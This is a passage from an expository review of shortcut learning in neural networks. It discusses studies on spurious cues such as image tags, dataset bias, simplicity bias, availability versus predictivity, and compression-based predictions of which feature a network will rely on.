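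The tag would have been easy to find by looking at the photographs. A random sample of 20 horse photographs would contain four tagged ones on average, and the chance of it containing none is about 1%. Recognizing that a line of small print might matter was harder, and as with the language benchmarks, people were not looking for this kind of clue.

A partial-input probe could have helped too. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024) describes a 2015 study in which Model and Shamir cut a small, seemingly blank piece of background from each image in several object-recognition benchmarks and used these pieces to detect bias. The same test on the bottom left corners of PASCAL VOC images would probably have drawn attention to the horse images.

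The Fisher vector classifier could count as a probe, since it is a linear rule on hand-designed features and simpler than a deep network. Anyone who had trained it first and checked its heatmaps would have found the tag before training the network. They might then have predicted, wrongly, that the network would use the tag too. This supports the second view better than the fact that the tag went unnoticed for so long, because knowing about the tag was not enough to tell which classifier would depend on it.

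Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest some reasons for the difference. The Fisher vector method divides each image into regions and describes them separately, which makes it easy to learn a clue that always appears in the same place. The network had already learned about similar animals from ImageNet, which has classes such as "zebra" and "sorrel" (a reddish-brown horse). Both facts were known before training, but the researchers offered them as an explanation afterwards.

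### Signals that people do not perceive

Careful inspection of a dataset can reveal a tag, but not a pattern that people cannot see. In 2011 Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros introduced "Name That Dataset", a game in which a classifier has to identify which dataset an image came from. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) repeated it with YFCC, CC and DataComp, three large collections of images from the internet. A network trained on a million images from each identified the source of 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

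Liu and He gave the same task to 20 people with a background in machine learning, who could look through the labelled training images for as long as they liked. The participants averaged 45.4%, and the 14 with experience in computer vision research did no better than the others. A network with only 7,000 parameters scored 72.4%. Liu and He also divided one collection at random into three artificial "datasets". Networks could memorise which dataset each training image came from, but they did no better than chance on new images, so the high scores on the real collections reflect differences between them.

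A model's ability to tell datasets apart is harmless in itself, but it becomes a shortcut when most of the positive examples come from one source and most of the negatives from another. This is one reason to worry about signals in X-rays that radiologists cannot see.

Liu and He tried to find out what the networks were using by distorting all the images before training. Accuracy was still 75.1% with heavy noise, 78.1% with heavy blur and 68.4% when they reduced the images to 32 by 32 pixels. They took this as evidence that the networks used more than low-level traces such as those left by compression, but said the form of the bias remained largely unclear.

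Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, found a simpler explanation for much of it. Image sizes differ between collections, and resizing the images to a common format leaves faint traces that depend on the original size. The researchers generated meaningless textures in two sizes and gave them to three classifiers trained on the real images. The classifiers assigned 75–83% of the 100-by-100 textures to DataComp, where images of that size are common, and 49–57% of the 640-by-640 textures to CC, where that size is more typical.

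In another experiment, Saleknia and Sabokrou shrank each image, enlarged it again and kept only the difference from the original. A network trained on these differences scored 88.5%, while the same type of network trained on ordinary images scored 84.2%. This does not completely isolate the effect of size, because the difference between a sharp image and a blurred copy also preserves the outlines of objects. When they instead added an extra resizing step to disturb the traces, accuracy fell sharply to 70.9%, but much of the remaining accuracy could come from traces that survived or from the content of the images.

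This weakens the argument from invisible signals. People could not see the traces in the resized images, but every image file records its width and height, so a chart of image sizes made before training would have shown that the collections differed. Two of Liu and He's participants had named high resolution as a sign of YFCC. A signal that people cannot see in an image can therefore still be easy to find by counting, if someone thinks to count the right property.

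The patterns in Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, are harder to dismiss in this way. Adversarial examples are inputs with changes too small for people to notice that make a model give a wrong answer. Ilyas and colleagues argue that these changes often alter real clues to the label. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. With labels *y* of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it is correlated with the label:

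E[ *y* · *f*(*x*) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if some correlation remains after an adversary makes the most damaging small change δ to each image:

E[ min over δ of *y* · *f*(*x* + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A *non-robust feature* is useful on ordinary images but loses its usefulness under such changes.

To test whether these features matter, Ilyas and colleagues took images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They changed each image very slightly so that a trained classifier assigned it to a different class, then relabelled it as that class. A photograph of a dog might look unchanged but now be labelled "cat". To a person, the entire new training set looked mislabelled.

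They then trained a new network on these images, and it achieved good accuracy on unaltered test photographs. The network must have learned to recognise cats from the tiny changes, because the visible shapes were those of dogs. The changes therefore resembled patterns in real photographs of cats. Nobody could have found these patterns by looking at the images, and the researchers needed a trained classifier to produce them.

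That is strong evidence for predictive patterns that people do not perceive, but not all of these patterns are shortcuts. They work on ordinary test images, and the experiment does not test whether they depend on the way the data was collected. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) separates non-robust features that are artifacts of the dataset from those entangled with visible features, and argues that non-robust features may be easier to interpret than they seem. Some adversarial examples do not involve non-robust features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots specific to one set of model weights.

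### The same data, different models

If two models trained on the same data rely on different clues, no one can tell from the data alone which clue a given model will use. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, attribute such differences to *underspecified* training procedures, meaning those that could return many models that do equally well on an ordinary test. These models may behave very differently on other data, and nothing in the procedure favors the one that people want.

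They distinguish this from cases where the shortcut improves the score, as when the tag predicted a disease better than the shape of the lesion did. In those cases, one would expect every well-trained model to have the same fault. In underspecified cases, a model that uses the core feature could score just as well, but training may produce one that doesn't use it.

Chance can determine how much a model relies on a shortcut, as a very small model illustrates. Suppose a core feature *a* and a shortcut *b* both equal the label *y*, which is +1 or −1, in every training example. The model's output is *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b*, and training adjusts the two weights to bring the output closer to *y*. Any weights that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly. Because *a* and *b* are always equal, each step of gradient descent, the standard training method, changes both weights by the same amount. The difference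 between the weights therefore stays at its initial value, which is usually random.

| Starting weights (core, shortcut) | Weights after training | Accuracy on ordinary test | Accuracy with the shortcut reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, −0.1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 100% | 100% |
| −0.1, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.6 | 100% | 0% |

When the shortcut is reversed, *b* equals −*y*, and the output becomes (*w*₁ − *w*₂)*y*. This has the right sign for the first model and the wrong sign for the second, although both had the same design and were trained on the same data.

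D'Amour and colleagues looked for this effect in realistic systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records. They trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random elements of training. After confirming that the models did equally well on ordinary data, they compared them on stress tests, which measured performance on separate subgroups, used data from a changed source, or altered a single input to see whether the answer changed. In every application, the models performed differently on stress tests. D'Amour and colleagues report that changing the seed alone can produce models that rely on different shortcuts.

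The horse classifiers also scored nearly the same while using different strategies. They are a weaker example, though, because they differed in both design and earlier training.

Underspecification is also a problem for the second view. If the random seed can change what a model relies on, then studying one trained model does not show what the next one will rely on, and a developer who retrains a model on the same data would have to examine it again. Inspecting the data can still reveal that two features always occur together, so that a model might learn to use either. Models do not always diverge, however. All four models that McCoy and colleagues tested on sentence pairs had learned the same three faulty rules.

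### Models without labels, and models that listen

Early work on Clever Hans effects mostly concerned models trained with labels. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) uses explanation methods that build on LRP and reports that the effects are also widespread in unsupervised models, which learn from data without labels. These models often produce general-purpose descriptions of images or text that other systems then use, so one flawed model can pass its shortcut on to many applications. Inspecting the data is also harder here, because nobody can count how often a feature occurs with a label before the labels exist.

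An earlier study, *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020), examined models that learn what normal examples look like and flag anything unusual. The researchers compared the pixels each model relied on with the pixels people had marked as abnormal. Every model sometimes flagged an image for the wrong reasons, and those reasons differed between models. Combining several models reduced the problem.

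More recent work tries to describe shortcuts in words, so that a person does not have to interpret heatmaps. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, tested this on shortcuts they deliberately built into datasets. They trained classifiers to recognise five kinds of sound: applause, dogs, birds, cars and liquids. In each dataset, every clip of one kind also contained a companion sound, such as laughter with applause, and no clip of the other four kinds did.

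To explain a classifier's decision, the method silences different tenth-of-a-second pieces of a clip and measures how the output changes. It keeps the most important tenth of the recording and has six audio-language models describe it. A text model then summarises the descriptions of 30 clips per class, and a concept counts only if at least three of the six models support it.

The researchers also tested each classifier on clips without the companion sound. A significant drop in its score meant that it had learned the shortcut.

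| Sound and companion | Score with companion | Score without | What the method reported about the companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 94.3% | 86.8% | "Laughter" |
| Bird, wind | 88.9% | 71.3% | "Continuous sound" |
| Car, male speech | 89.7% | 76.7% | "Male speech" |
| Liquid, female speech | 84.7% | 57.9% | "Speaking" |
| Dog, clock | 79.1% | 79.7% | Nothing |

The classifiers learned four of the five shortcuts, and the method clearly described three. It described wind only as "continuous sound", but a person could play the clips to find out what that meant.

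The dog and clock pair is evidence for the second view. The clock predicted the label as perfectly as the other companion sounds did, yet the classifier showed no sign of depending on it. An inspector who counted which sounds occurred together would have listed all five pairs as shortcuts and been wrong about the clock. But that simple count would also have found all four shortcuts the classifier learned, including the wind, because the recordings came with labels for the sounds in them, which the researchers used to build the pairs.

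The descriptions also need checking. For an applause classifier trained without laughter, the method produced the descriptions "explosion" and "beep". The researchers attribute "explosion" to a misheard burst of applause and "beep" to music cut into short pieces. Half of the 30 applause clips had labels related to music.

### What explanations miss

Lapuschkin and colleagues could recognise the horse tag because the highlighted corner contained something distinctive. A heatmap shows which pixels matter, but not which of their properties matter. If a classifier relies on the blur of a background, for instance, a heatmap that highlights the background might only suggest that the classifier uses the scenery.

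Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this by planting artificial signals in training data, so that they knew which models relied on them. They examined three kinds of explanation: methods that highlight parts of the input, methods that measure a model's response to a concept, and methods that rank the most influential training examples. All three were ineffective when the user did not already know what the signal was, especially if it was hard to see, like a blurred background. The highlighting methods also suggested that models relied on planted signals when they did not. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, proposes a different way to evaluate explanation methods and suggests that some may detect unknown shortcuts.

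Better explanations might make it easier to connect a model's shortcuts to its training data. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trace a prediction back to particular regions of particular training images. They measure how similarly a training image and a test image would change the model's weights, then calculate which pixels of the training image most affect that similarity. They report that this exposes shortcuts based on small patches that ordinary heatmaps miss. A person can therefore use the trained model to find which part of the dataset to inspect.

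Heatmaps are also easy to over-interpret. Bacha and George cite earlier work in which some methods produced similar maps even after researchers replaced a model's learned weights with random ones. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, discuss the criticism that heatmaps often help people form intuitions without giving them a claim they can test. They add that people often discover shortcuts by chance or intuition. The researchers who found the horse tag tested its effect by removing it from a picture of a horse and adding it to a picture of a car, which they could do only because they had recognised the tag in the corner of the image.

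## The view that the data and a theory of learning together are enough

The deep network did not use the copyright tag on the horse photographs, and the audio classifier did not use the ticking clock, although each cue was good evidence for a label. On the second view, someone had to train the models to find this out. On the third view, rules determine which regularities a model uses, so a person who knew both the data and the learner could have predicted the result. They would need to know how often each feature agrees with the label, as well as the learner's inductive bias, which is its tendency to arrive at some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well.

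### A digit beside a photograph

Neural networks have a simplicity bias, meaning that they tend to learn simple rules even when more complicated ones would also fit the data. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested how strong this bias can be by making images that each joined a handwritten digit from the standard MNIST collection to a small photograph from CIFAR-10. Images in one class paired a zero with a car, and images in the other paired a one with a truck. Either half was enough to do well, since the digit gave the label perfectly and a network trained on the photographs alone got 95.4% right.

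Four standard image networks scored 100% on the joined images, and all of them used only the digit. Shah and colleagues showed this by replacing one half of each test image with the same half of another image chosen at random. Replacing the digits reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while replacing the photographs changed neither their accuracy nor their confidence.

The theory needs a definition of simplicity that can be applied before training, because calling the digit "simple" on the grounds that the networks used it would explain nothing. Shah and colleagues measure the simplicity of a single-number feature by counting the straight pieces in the boundary between the classes. If all positive examples lie above zero and all negative ones below, one threshold is enough. If the classes alternate in five bands, four are needed. They trained networks on data with one single-threshold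 feature and up to 249 banded ones, each of which predicted the class perfectly, and the networks used only the single-threshold feature.

They then made the simple feature less reliable. In 10% of the examples it carried no information, so a model that used it alone could get at most 95% right, while every banded feature still predicted the label perfectly. The networks kept using the simple feature and scored about 94–95% on an ordinary test set, although the same kinds of network scored 100% when the simple feature was missing. Ranking the features by reliability would therefore have led to the wrong prediction about which one the networks would use.

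Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, repeated the experiment with digits and photographs on a small four-layer network, which also used only the digits. Switching to Muon, a newer training algorithm, made no difference. Yunis then retrained the network many times, each time blocking the directions in its weights that had been strongest in earlier rounds. In later rounds the network did use the photographs, and exchanging the cars and trucks raised its error rate to over 60%. The data was the same in every round, so a forecast based only on the data could not have been right for both the early and the late rounds.

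Most people would guess that a zero and a one are easier to tell apart than a car and a truck. It is less obvious whether a line of small print is easier to learn than the outline of a horse, and nobody can count the straight pieces in a boundary between classes of real photographs to find out.

### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties that affect whether a model uses a feature. *Predictivity* is how reliably the feature indicates the label in the training data, and *availability* is how easily a given learner can extract it. In the paper's experiments, a shortcut is more available but less predictive than the core feature.

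They built artificial datasets in which they could set each property separately. Every example has a label *y*, which is +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers, *z*ₛ for the shortcut and *z*꜀ for the core feature. Each number comes from a bell curve with a standard deviation of one, centred on μ for positive examples and on −μ for negative ones. The predictivity ρ of a feature is the probability that its sign matches the label:

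ρ = Pr( *y* = sign(*z*) ) = Φ(μ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A μ of 1.28 gives a predictivity of 90%, and a μ of 1.04 gives 85%. The two numbers are then combined into an input *x* with 100 coordinates:

*x* = αₛ*z*ₛ*w*ₛ + α꜀*z*꜀*w*꜀

Here *w*ₛ and *w*꜀ are random directions, and the amplifications αₛ and α꜀ set how much of the input each feature takes up. Doubling αₛ makes the shortcut more available without making it more reliable. Hermann and colleagues could also make a feature less available by first passing it through several layers of a random network.

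The small linear model from the previous section shows why amplification might matter. Its random starting weights determined which feature it relied on. If the shortcut were ten times as large, each training step would change the shortcut's weight ten times as much, and the outcome would no longer depend on the starting weights.

| Starting weights (core, shortcut) | Core feature's share of the output | Shortcut's share of the output | Accuracy with the shortcut reversed |
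|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, −0.1 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0% |
| −0.1, 0.1 | −0.10 | 1.10 | 0% |

With equal amplification, the model in the first row got everything right when the shortcut was reversed. This partly answers the argument from underspecification. Chance may determine which of two equally available features a model relies on, but a large enough difference in availability can outweigh chance.

The best possible classifier may itself rely on a shortcut, as with the tag on the medical images, so Hermann and colleagues define *shortcut bias* as the difference from that classifier:

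bias = reliance of the model − reliance of the optimal classifier

To measure reliance, they have the classifier label *n* = 900 points spread evenly over the possible values of the two features, and calculate

reliance = (2/*n*) × ( |Σᵢ *ŷ*ᵢ sign(*z*ₛ,ᵢ)| − |Σᵢ *ŷ*ᵢ sign(*z*꜀,ᵢ)| )

where *ŷ*ᵢ is 1 if the classifier calls point *i* positive and 0 if it does not. A classifier that follows only the shortcut scores +1, and one that follows only the core feature scores −1.

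In the main experiments, the core feature had a predictivity of 90%, and its correlation with the shortcut was 0.6 within each class. If the shortcut's predictivity is 85%, the optimal classifier gives the core feature about two and a half times as much weight as the shortcut. Networks trained on data in which the shortcut was amplified 64 times gave the shortcut more influence than the optimal classifier does. This bias toward the shortcut grew as Hermann and colleagues added layers. It was also larger in networks with a nonlinear step between layers (such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero) than in purely linear ones.

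The same thing happened with images. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features, and trained ResNet-18, a common image network, to classify the pictures. When both shapes were equally predictive, the network favoured the larger one. When one shape was four times the size of the other, the network was biased toward the larger shape even if it was less predictive. This may help explain why networks often depend on backgrounds, and perhaps on texture, since both tend to cover much of a picture.

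Hermann and colleagues also used Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds in which the background usually matches the bird. They kept the bird's predictivity at 99% and varied the background's. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds fell much more than it would have for the optimal classifier, and they concluded that the background was more available than the bird. They inferred this availability from the trained network's behavior, so using it to forecast that behavior would be circular.

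Their next experiment avoids the problem. They suspected in advance that enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background and removing the background's colour would each make the background less available. Each change raised the accuracy on birds shown against the wrong background. A person could measure how much of a picture the background covers without training a model.

### What kernels explain

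Hermann and colleagues used the *neural tangent kernel* to look for a mathematical reason for the bias. This function measures how much training a network on one example changes its output for another. In an extremely wide network, the kernel hardly changes during training, so it largely determines what the network learns. The network's output becomes a weighted sum of patterns called the kernel's eigenfunctions.

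On the two-feature data, a linear network's output depends on only one such pattern, which is how far an input lies along the line between the centres of the two classes. Amplifying a feature changes the weight on this pattern, which scales the outputs for all inputs by the same factor. A ReLU network has a second, curved pattern. Amplifying a feature changes the weights on the two patterns by different amounts, so the mixture changes, and so does the network's sensitivity to each feature.

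The difference between the network's sensitivity to feature 1 and to feature 2 has the same sign as

α₁²μ₁² − α₂²μ₂²

so the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of amplification and μ. By this rule, a shortcut with a predictivity of 70% (μ = 0.52) outweighs a core feature with a predictivity of 90% (μ = 1.28) once its amplification is about 2.4 times as large. The rule gives the direction of the effect but is a poor guide to its size, since the difference first appears in the ninth derivative of their measure. The derivation also assumes a network with one very wide hidden layer, very little variation within each class and an approximation to the ReLU kernel.

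The result for linear networks is narrower than it sounds. Amplification did decide the outcome in the small linear model above, because two identical features left the best weights undetermined. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, found another exception by allowing the examples to vary more. They treat the data as a set of clusters, with most of the examples in clusters that have the shortcut. Suppose the cluster centres are at right angles to one another and all at distance 1 from the origin. A linear network that minimises squared error then gives the direction of each cluster a weight of this size:

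weight = π / (*v* + π)

where π is the cluster's share of the data and *v* is the average variance within clusters. Take one cluster with 95% of the examples and another with 5%. If *v* is 0.01, their weights are 0.99 and 0.83, which are nearly equal. If *v* is 0.5, they are 0.66 and 0.09. A linear network can therefore favour a shortcut as well, when the groups are unequal and the examples vary. Both π and *v* are properties of the data that someone could measure before training.

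### Counting the cost in bits

None of this explains how the choice depends on the size of the dataset. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, address this with the minimum description length principle, which treats learning as compression. Imagine sending the labels of a dataset to someone who already has the images. You could send every label separately, or you could send a rule for predicting the labels, followed by corrections where the rule is wrong. The best rule is the one that makes the whole message shortest:

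total cost = *L*(*p*) + *N* × *D*(*p*)

*L*(*p*) is the number of bits needed to describe the model *p*. *N* is the number of training examples, and *D*(*p*) is the average number of extra bits per label that *p* needs compared with a model that knows the true probabilities. For a given model, *L*(*p*) stays fixed as *N* grows, while the total number of extra bits, *N* × *D*(*p*), increases.

In a made-up example, a core feature always gives the right label and takes 4,800 bits to describe, while a shortcut is right 90% of the time and takes 100 bits to describe. The core feature needs no corrections. Correcting the shortcut's errors takes −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits per label.

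| Training examples | Total cost of shortcut (bits) | Total cost of core feature (bits) | Cheaper rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 570 | 4,800 | Shortcut |
| 10,000 | 4,800 | 4,800 | Equal |
| 100,000 | 47,100 | 4,800 | Core feature |

The switch comes where the two totals are equal:

*N* = ( *L*(core) − *L*(shortcut) ) / ( *D*(shortcut) − *D*(core) )

Here that is 4,700 / 0.47, or 10,000 examples. The switch comes later if the core feature is more complicated and earlier if the shortcut is less reliable.

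The formula also covers cases where more data does not help. If both features are perfectly reliable, the denominator is zero and the learner uses the simpler rule at any dataset size, which is consistent with the networks that used digits and ignored photographs. If the shortcut is more reliable than the core feature, as the tag was, the formula predicts that the learner will keep using the shortcut however much data is added.

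In Shah and colleagues' experiment, the networks kept using the noisy feature although they had enough data to learn the banded features on their own. This may not be a counterexample, because the noisy feature was uninformative for only a tenth of the examples. Encoding the label of an uninformative example takes one bit, so dropping the feature would save only 0.1 bits per label on average. The learner would need ten examples to offset each extra bit of description. The networks might have switched with a larger training set.

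### Predicting when a network will switch

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on a version of Colored MNIST, a dataset in which the colour of a handwritten digit is linked to the label. The task was to tell whether the digit was below five. In one setting, the digit always predicted the label correctly, and the colour predicted it correctly 75% of the time. They trained small fully connected networks on datasets of different sizes. To measure what each network relied on, they shuffled one feature at a time among the test images and recorded how far the accuracy fell. Networks trained on little data relied on colour, and networks trained on more data relied on the digit, as the theory predicts.

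In another setting, more data led networks to rely on a shortcut. The digit now gave the right answer only 85% of the time. The images were split into two groups, and each image had a pattern of pixels along its right edge, drawn from 50 patterns specific to its group. A given colour indicated one label in the first group and the opposite label in the second. Neither the colour nor the edge pattern predicted the label by itself, but together they predicted it perfectly, like the two code words that Feng and colleagues hid in sentence pairs. This rule was complex because a network had to memorise 100 patterns to use it. Networks relied on the digit most when the amount of training data was intermediate, and switched to the colour and edge pattern when they had enough data. A developer who suspected a shortcut and responded by collecting more images of the same kind would have made this network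 depend on one.

Across many variations of these settings, Marty and colleagues compared the dataset size at which the theory predicted a switch with the size at which the networks' main feature changed. The correlation was 0.976, and the predicted and observed sizes were close to equal. The main difference was that the theory predicts a sudden switch, while the networks changed gradually and used both features for a while.

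This is the strongest result for the third view, although the forecast took a lot of work. To estimate the description length of a rule, Marty and colleagues shuffled every feature except one. They trained a network on a small part of the data, measured its errors on the next part, and repeated this with more and more data. The sum of the excess errors gives the description length in bits, so a rule has a short description if the network needs few examples to learn it. They had to train a network from scratch at each step, which they describe as extremely demanding computationally, even for small networks and simple images.

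Making such a forecast requires knowing the features, being able to shuffle each one separately, and doing more training than the full model needs, so few people would call it inspection. The forecast is still a fair test of the theory, because the description lengths came from networks that each learned from one informative feature, and the results predicted what other networks would do when several features were informative at once.

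### How a shortcut holds back the core feature

The compression account predicts which rule a learner should end up with, but not how training gets there. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved a theorem about the process of training with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts a network's weights a little after each small batch of examples.

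The inputs are lists of *d* numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule called exclusive-or (XOR). Neither of these numbers helps predict the label without the other. The third number is a shortcut that equals the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units.

Early in training, the weights for the shortcut and for XOR both grow by a roughly constant proportion at each step. But the shortcut also gets a direct push about √*d* times as large, because a single number that matches the label affects the weights immediately. The shortcut soon dominates, and by then the network gets nearly every example right with confidence. Since its errors drive learning, the XOR weights almost stop growing.

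According to the theorem, as *d* increases, accuracy tends to 100% on examples where the shortcut is right and to 0% where it is wrong. This happens even when the network has about as much data as it would need to learn XOR without the shortcut. The result holds with high probability over the random starting weights and batches, so in this setting chance has little influence on what the network relies on.

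The main condition is that exceptions to the shortcut must be very rare, with λ shrinking faster than 1/log *d*. When LaBonte and Muthukumar kept λ fixed at a larger value in simulations, some neurons eventually learned XOR while others kept the shortcut. They also analysed a simplified version with a single neuron, in which the XOR weight always overtakes the shortcut eventually. By their formula, if the XOR weight starts at 0.01, this takes about 4.7 times as long when 1% of the examples are exceptions as when 10% are.

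This is one reason that counting the exceptions to lexical overlap in MultiNLI was informative, although a theorem about networks with one hidden layer is weak evidence about BERT. A forecaster must also know how long training will last, because the same network, trained on the same data, may rely on the shortcut if a developer stops training early and on the core feature if training continues.

### Different learners, different choices

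In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) used the same artificial data to compare multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain fully connected networks, with Transformers, the design used in most language models. The features were *parities*. The network receives a string of *d* bits, and the label depends on whether the number of ones in a hidden half of the positions is odd or even. A longer string makes the feature less available, and random errors in the labels make it less predictive.

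The MLPs handled long strings better than the Transformers did, especially when trained on more data, but they handled noisy labels worse and often memorised the errors. A forecaster who knew the predictivity and length of every feature could therefore still need to make different predictions for the two networks. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the architecture, because the Transformers had about 35 times as many parameters as the MLPs and used different training settings.

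The Transformer results also show that more data helps only if training lasts long enough to use it. The table gives the Transformers' test accuracy on an 18-bit feature with no noise, where guessing would get 50%.

| Training examples | Same number of training steps for all | Steps in proportion to the data |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 53.7% | 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 75.7% | 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 54.9% | 61.0% |
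| 80,000 | 50.1% | 100.0% |

Marty and colleagues trained their networks until they stopped improving, so their switching points may not hold for a model whose training stops earlier. Paren trained networks on data with two features of different reliability. With a fixed number of steps, the Transformer trained on 80,000 examples could not fit its training data. When Paren gave the Transformers steps in proportion to the data, both kinds of network used the more reliable feature once they had at least 80,000 examples, which agrees with the compression account.

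### Measuring availability before training

Predictivity has a standard definition, but availability does not. Researchers have proposed several measures of availability besides counting thresholds or bits. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023), for example, defines simplicity bias as a network's dependence on a low-dimensional projection of its input, meaning a small number of combinations of the input values. Paren suspects the measures mostly agree outside specially constructed cases. If so, the lack of a single definition matters less than whether anyone can calculate one of the measures before training.

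The easiest measure to calculate is each feature's share of the variance in the raw data, which requires no network. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports that networks first learn the features that vary most across that data. In a version of Colored MNIST where 90% of the images in one class were red and 90% in the other were green, differences in average colour accounted for 25.43% of the pixel variance. But a small copyright tag, like the one the Fisher vector classifier depended on, contributes very little to the pixel variance of a set of photographs. That classifier did not work on raw pixels, so a forecaster would have had to measure the variance in the features it used.

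Another possibility is to examine the network before training. Hermann and colleagues describe a 2020 study in which Katherine Hermann and Andrew Lampinen trained networks on images with two equally predictive features. The networks usually came to represent the feature that a linear classifier could more easily read from their internal activity before training.

Lim and colleagues use the kernel in a similar way. If *g* is a list of the labels that a feature would assign to the training examples, and *K* is the table of kernel values for every pair of examples, they define the feature's availability as

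*A* = *g*ᵀ*Kg* / ( ‖*g*‖² ‖*K*‖ )

The value is high when examples with the same label affect one another strongly in training, which makes the label quick to learn. In a test of this, a small patch was added to MNIST digits as a shortcut, and its availability rose as it was enlarged from a single pixel to a seven-by-seven square.

On two sets of realistic images, Waterbirds and the celebrity photographs in CelebA, they found that the shortcut labels were more available than the correct ones, as the theory predicts. But the formula needs a label for every example, and someone has to decide which feature the labels describe. In photographs the candidate features overlap and are unlabelled, which is why so many of these experiments use coloured digits and joined pictures. Lim and colleagues found that even the obvious candidate, the background, did not always match what the network had learned.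 They obtained their shortcut labels by training the network and studying its predictions by hand.

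## The view that data alone cannot tell a shortcut from a sound clue

Whether a network should use a feature depends on where people will use the network and what for, as in the example of grass and cows. Knowing which feature it will use does not settle this. Researchers call a correlation "spurious" when they think a model should not use it. On the fourth view, "spurious" describes how a correlation relates to a purpose. A table of counts records the correlation, but not the purpose or how the correlation arose.

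### Two histories behind one table

Take a made-up dataset for detecting a fungus from photographs of leaves. A laboratory tested every leaf for infection, with these results:

| | Brown spots | No spots |
|---|---|---|
| Infected | 900 | 100 |
| Healthy | 100 | 900 |

Labelling every spotted leaf infected and every other leaf healthy is correct for 90% of these leaves. The counts could have arisen in at least two ways. In the first, the fungus kills patches of the leaf, which turn brown. A tenth of infected leaves have no spots, and insects cause similar spots on a tenth of healthy ones. In the second, the fungus has no visible effect. The plant gets brown spots every autumn, infected or not, and the photographers photographed 900 of the infected leaves and 100 of the healthy ones in autumn and the rest in summer.

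The difference matters once someone applies the rule to summer leaves, half of which are infected. If the first history is true, the rule is still right 90% of the time. If the second is true, no leaf has spots, so the rule classifies them all as healthy and is right half the time. Collecting more leaves in the same way would not reveal which history is true, and neither would examining the spots more closely if both kinds look alike.

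A record of the dates would help. In the second history, every autumn leaf has spots, so spots do not predict infection among leaves from the same season. But the date does predict infection, and the counts do not show whether the fungus spreads in autumn or the photographers' schedule created the link.

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this in *ZIN*. They treat a feature as sound if it directly causes the label. They proved that if a dataset pools several sources and contains a spurious feature, another process could have produced exactly the same data with that feature among the sound ones. In their example, the same coloured digits from two sources could come from a process where shape determines the label, with some errors, and colour is spurious, or from one where colour and shape swap roles.

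| Version | Shape matches label (source 1, source 2) | Colour matches label (source 1, source 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Shape is sound | 75%, 75% | 80%, 90% |
| Colour is sound | 80%, 70% | 85%, 85% |

Pooling the sources in equal parts makes the two versions identical. Shape matches the label in 75% of images, colour in 85% and both in 63.75%. Lin and colleagues then tested models on images where the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time. A method that had to guess the sources scored 67.2% when shape was the sound clue but 17.8% when colour was. A method that knew the sources scored 66.4% and 84.7% in the same two cases. The first method's built-in assumptions suited only one version.

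The strength of a feature's correlation with the label also does not show whether the feature is a shortcut. *FiLoRA* (2026) reports that in RAVDESS, a collection of recordings of actors expressing emotions, superficial visual features carried about as much information about the label as facial expressions did.

Even a lack of correlation does not prove that a feature has no effect, as Fawkes and Evans (2023) show in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*. Suppose half of the reviews that name a certain actor are positive, and so are half of those that do not. Naming the actor might never change the verdict, might always reverse it, or might reverse it in the same fraction of good and bad reviews. The data would show the same proportions in every case.

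### Competency problems

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a strict rule that avoids questions of history. In a language-understanding task, they argue, no single word should reveal anything about the label:

p(label given word) = 1 / (number of labels), for every word

They call tasks that satisfy this assumption *competency problems*, and count any detectable departure from it in a dataset as an artifact. They reason that meaning comes from how words combine. A fluent speaker knows that "amazing" can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, so would not judge a review by that word alone.

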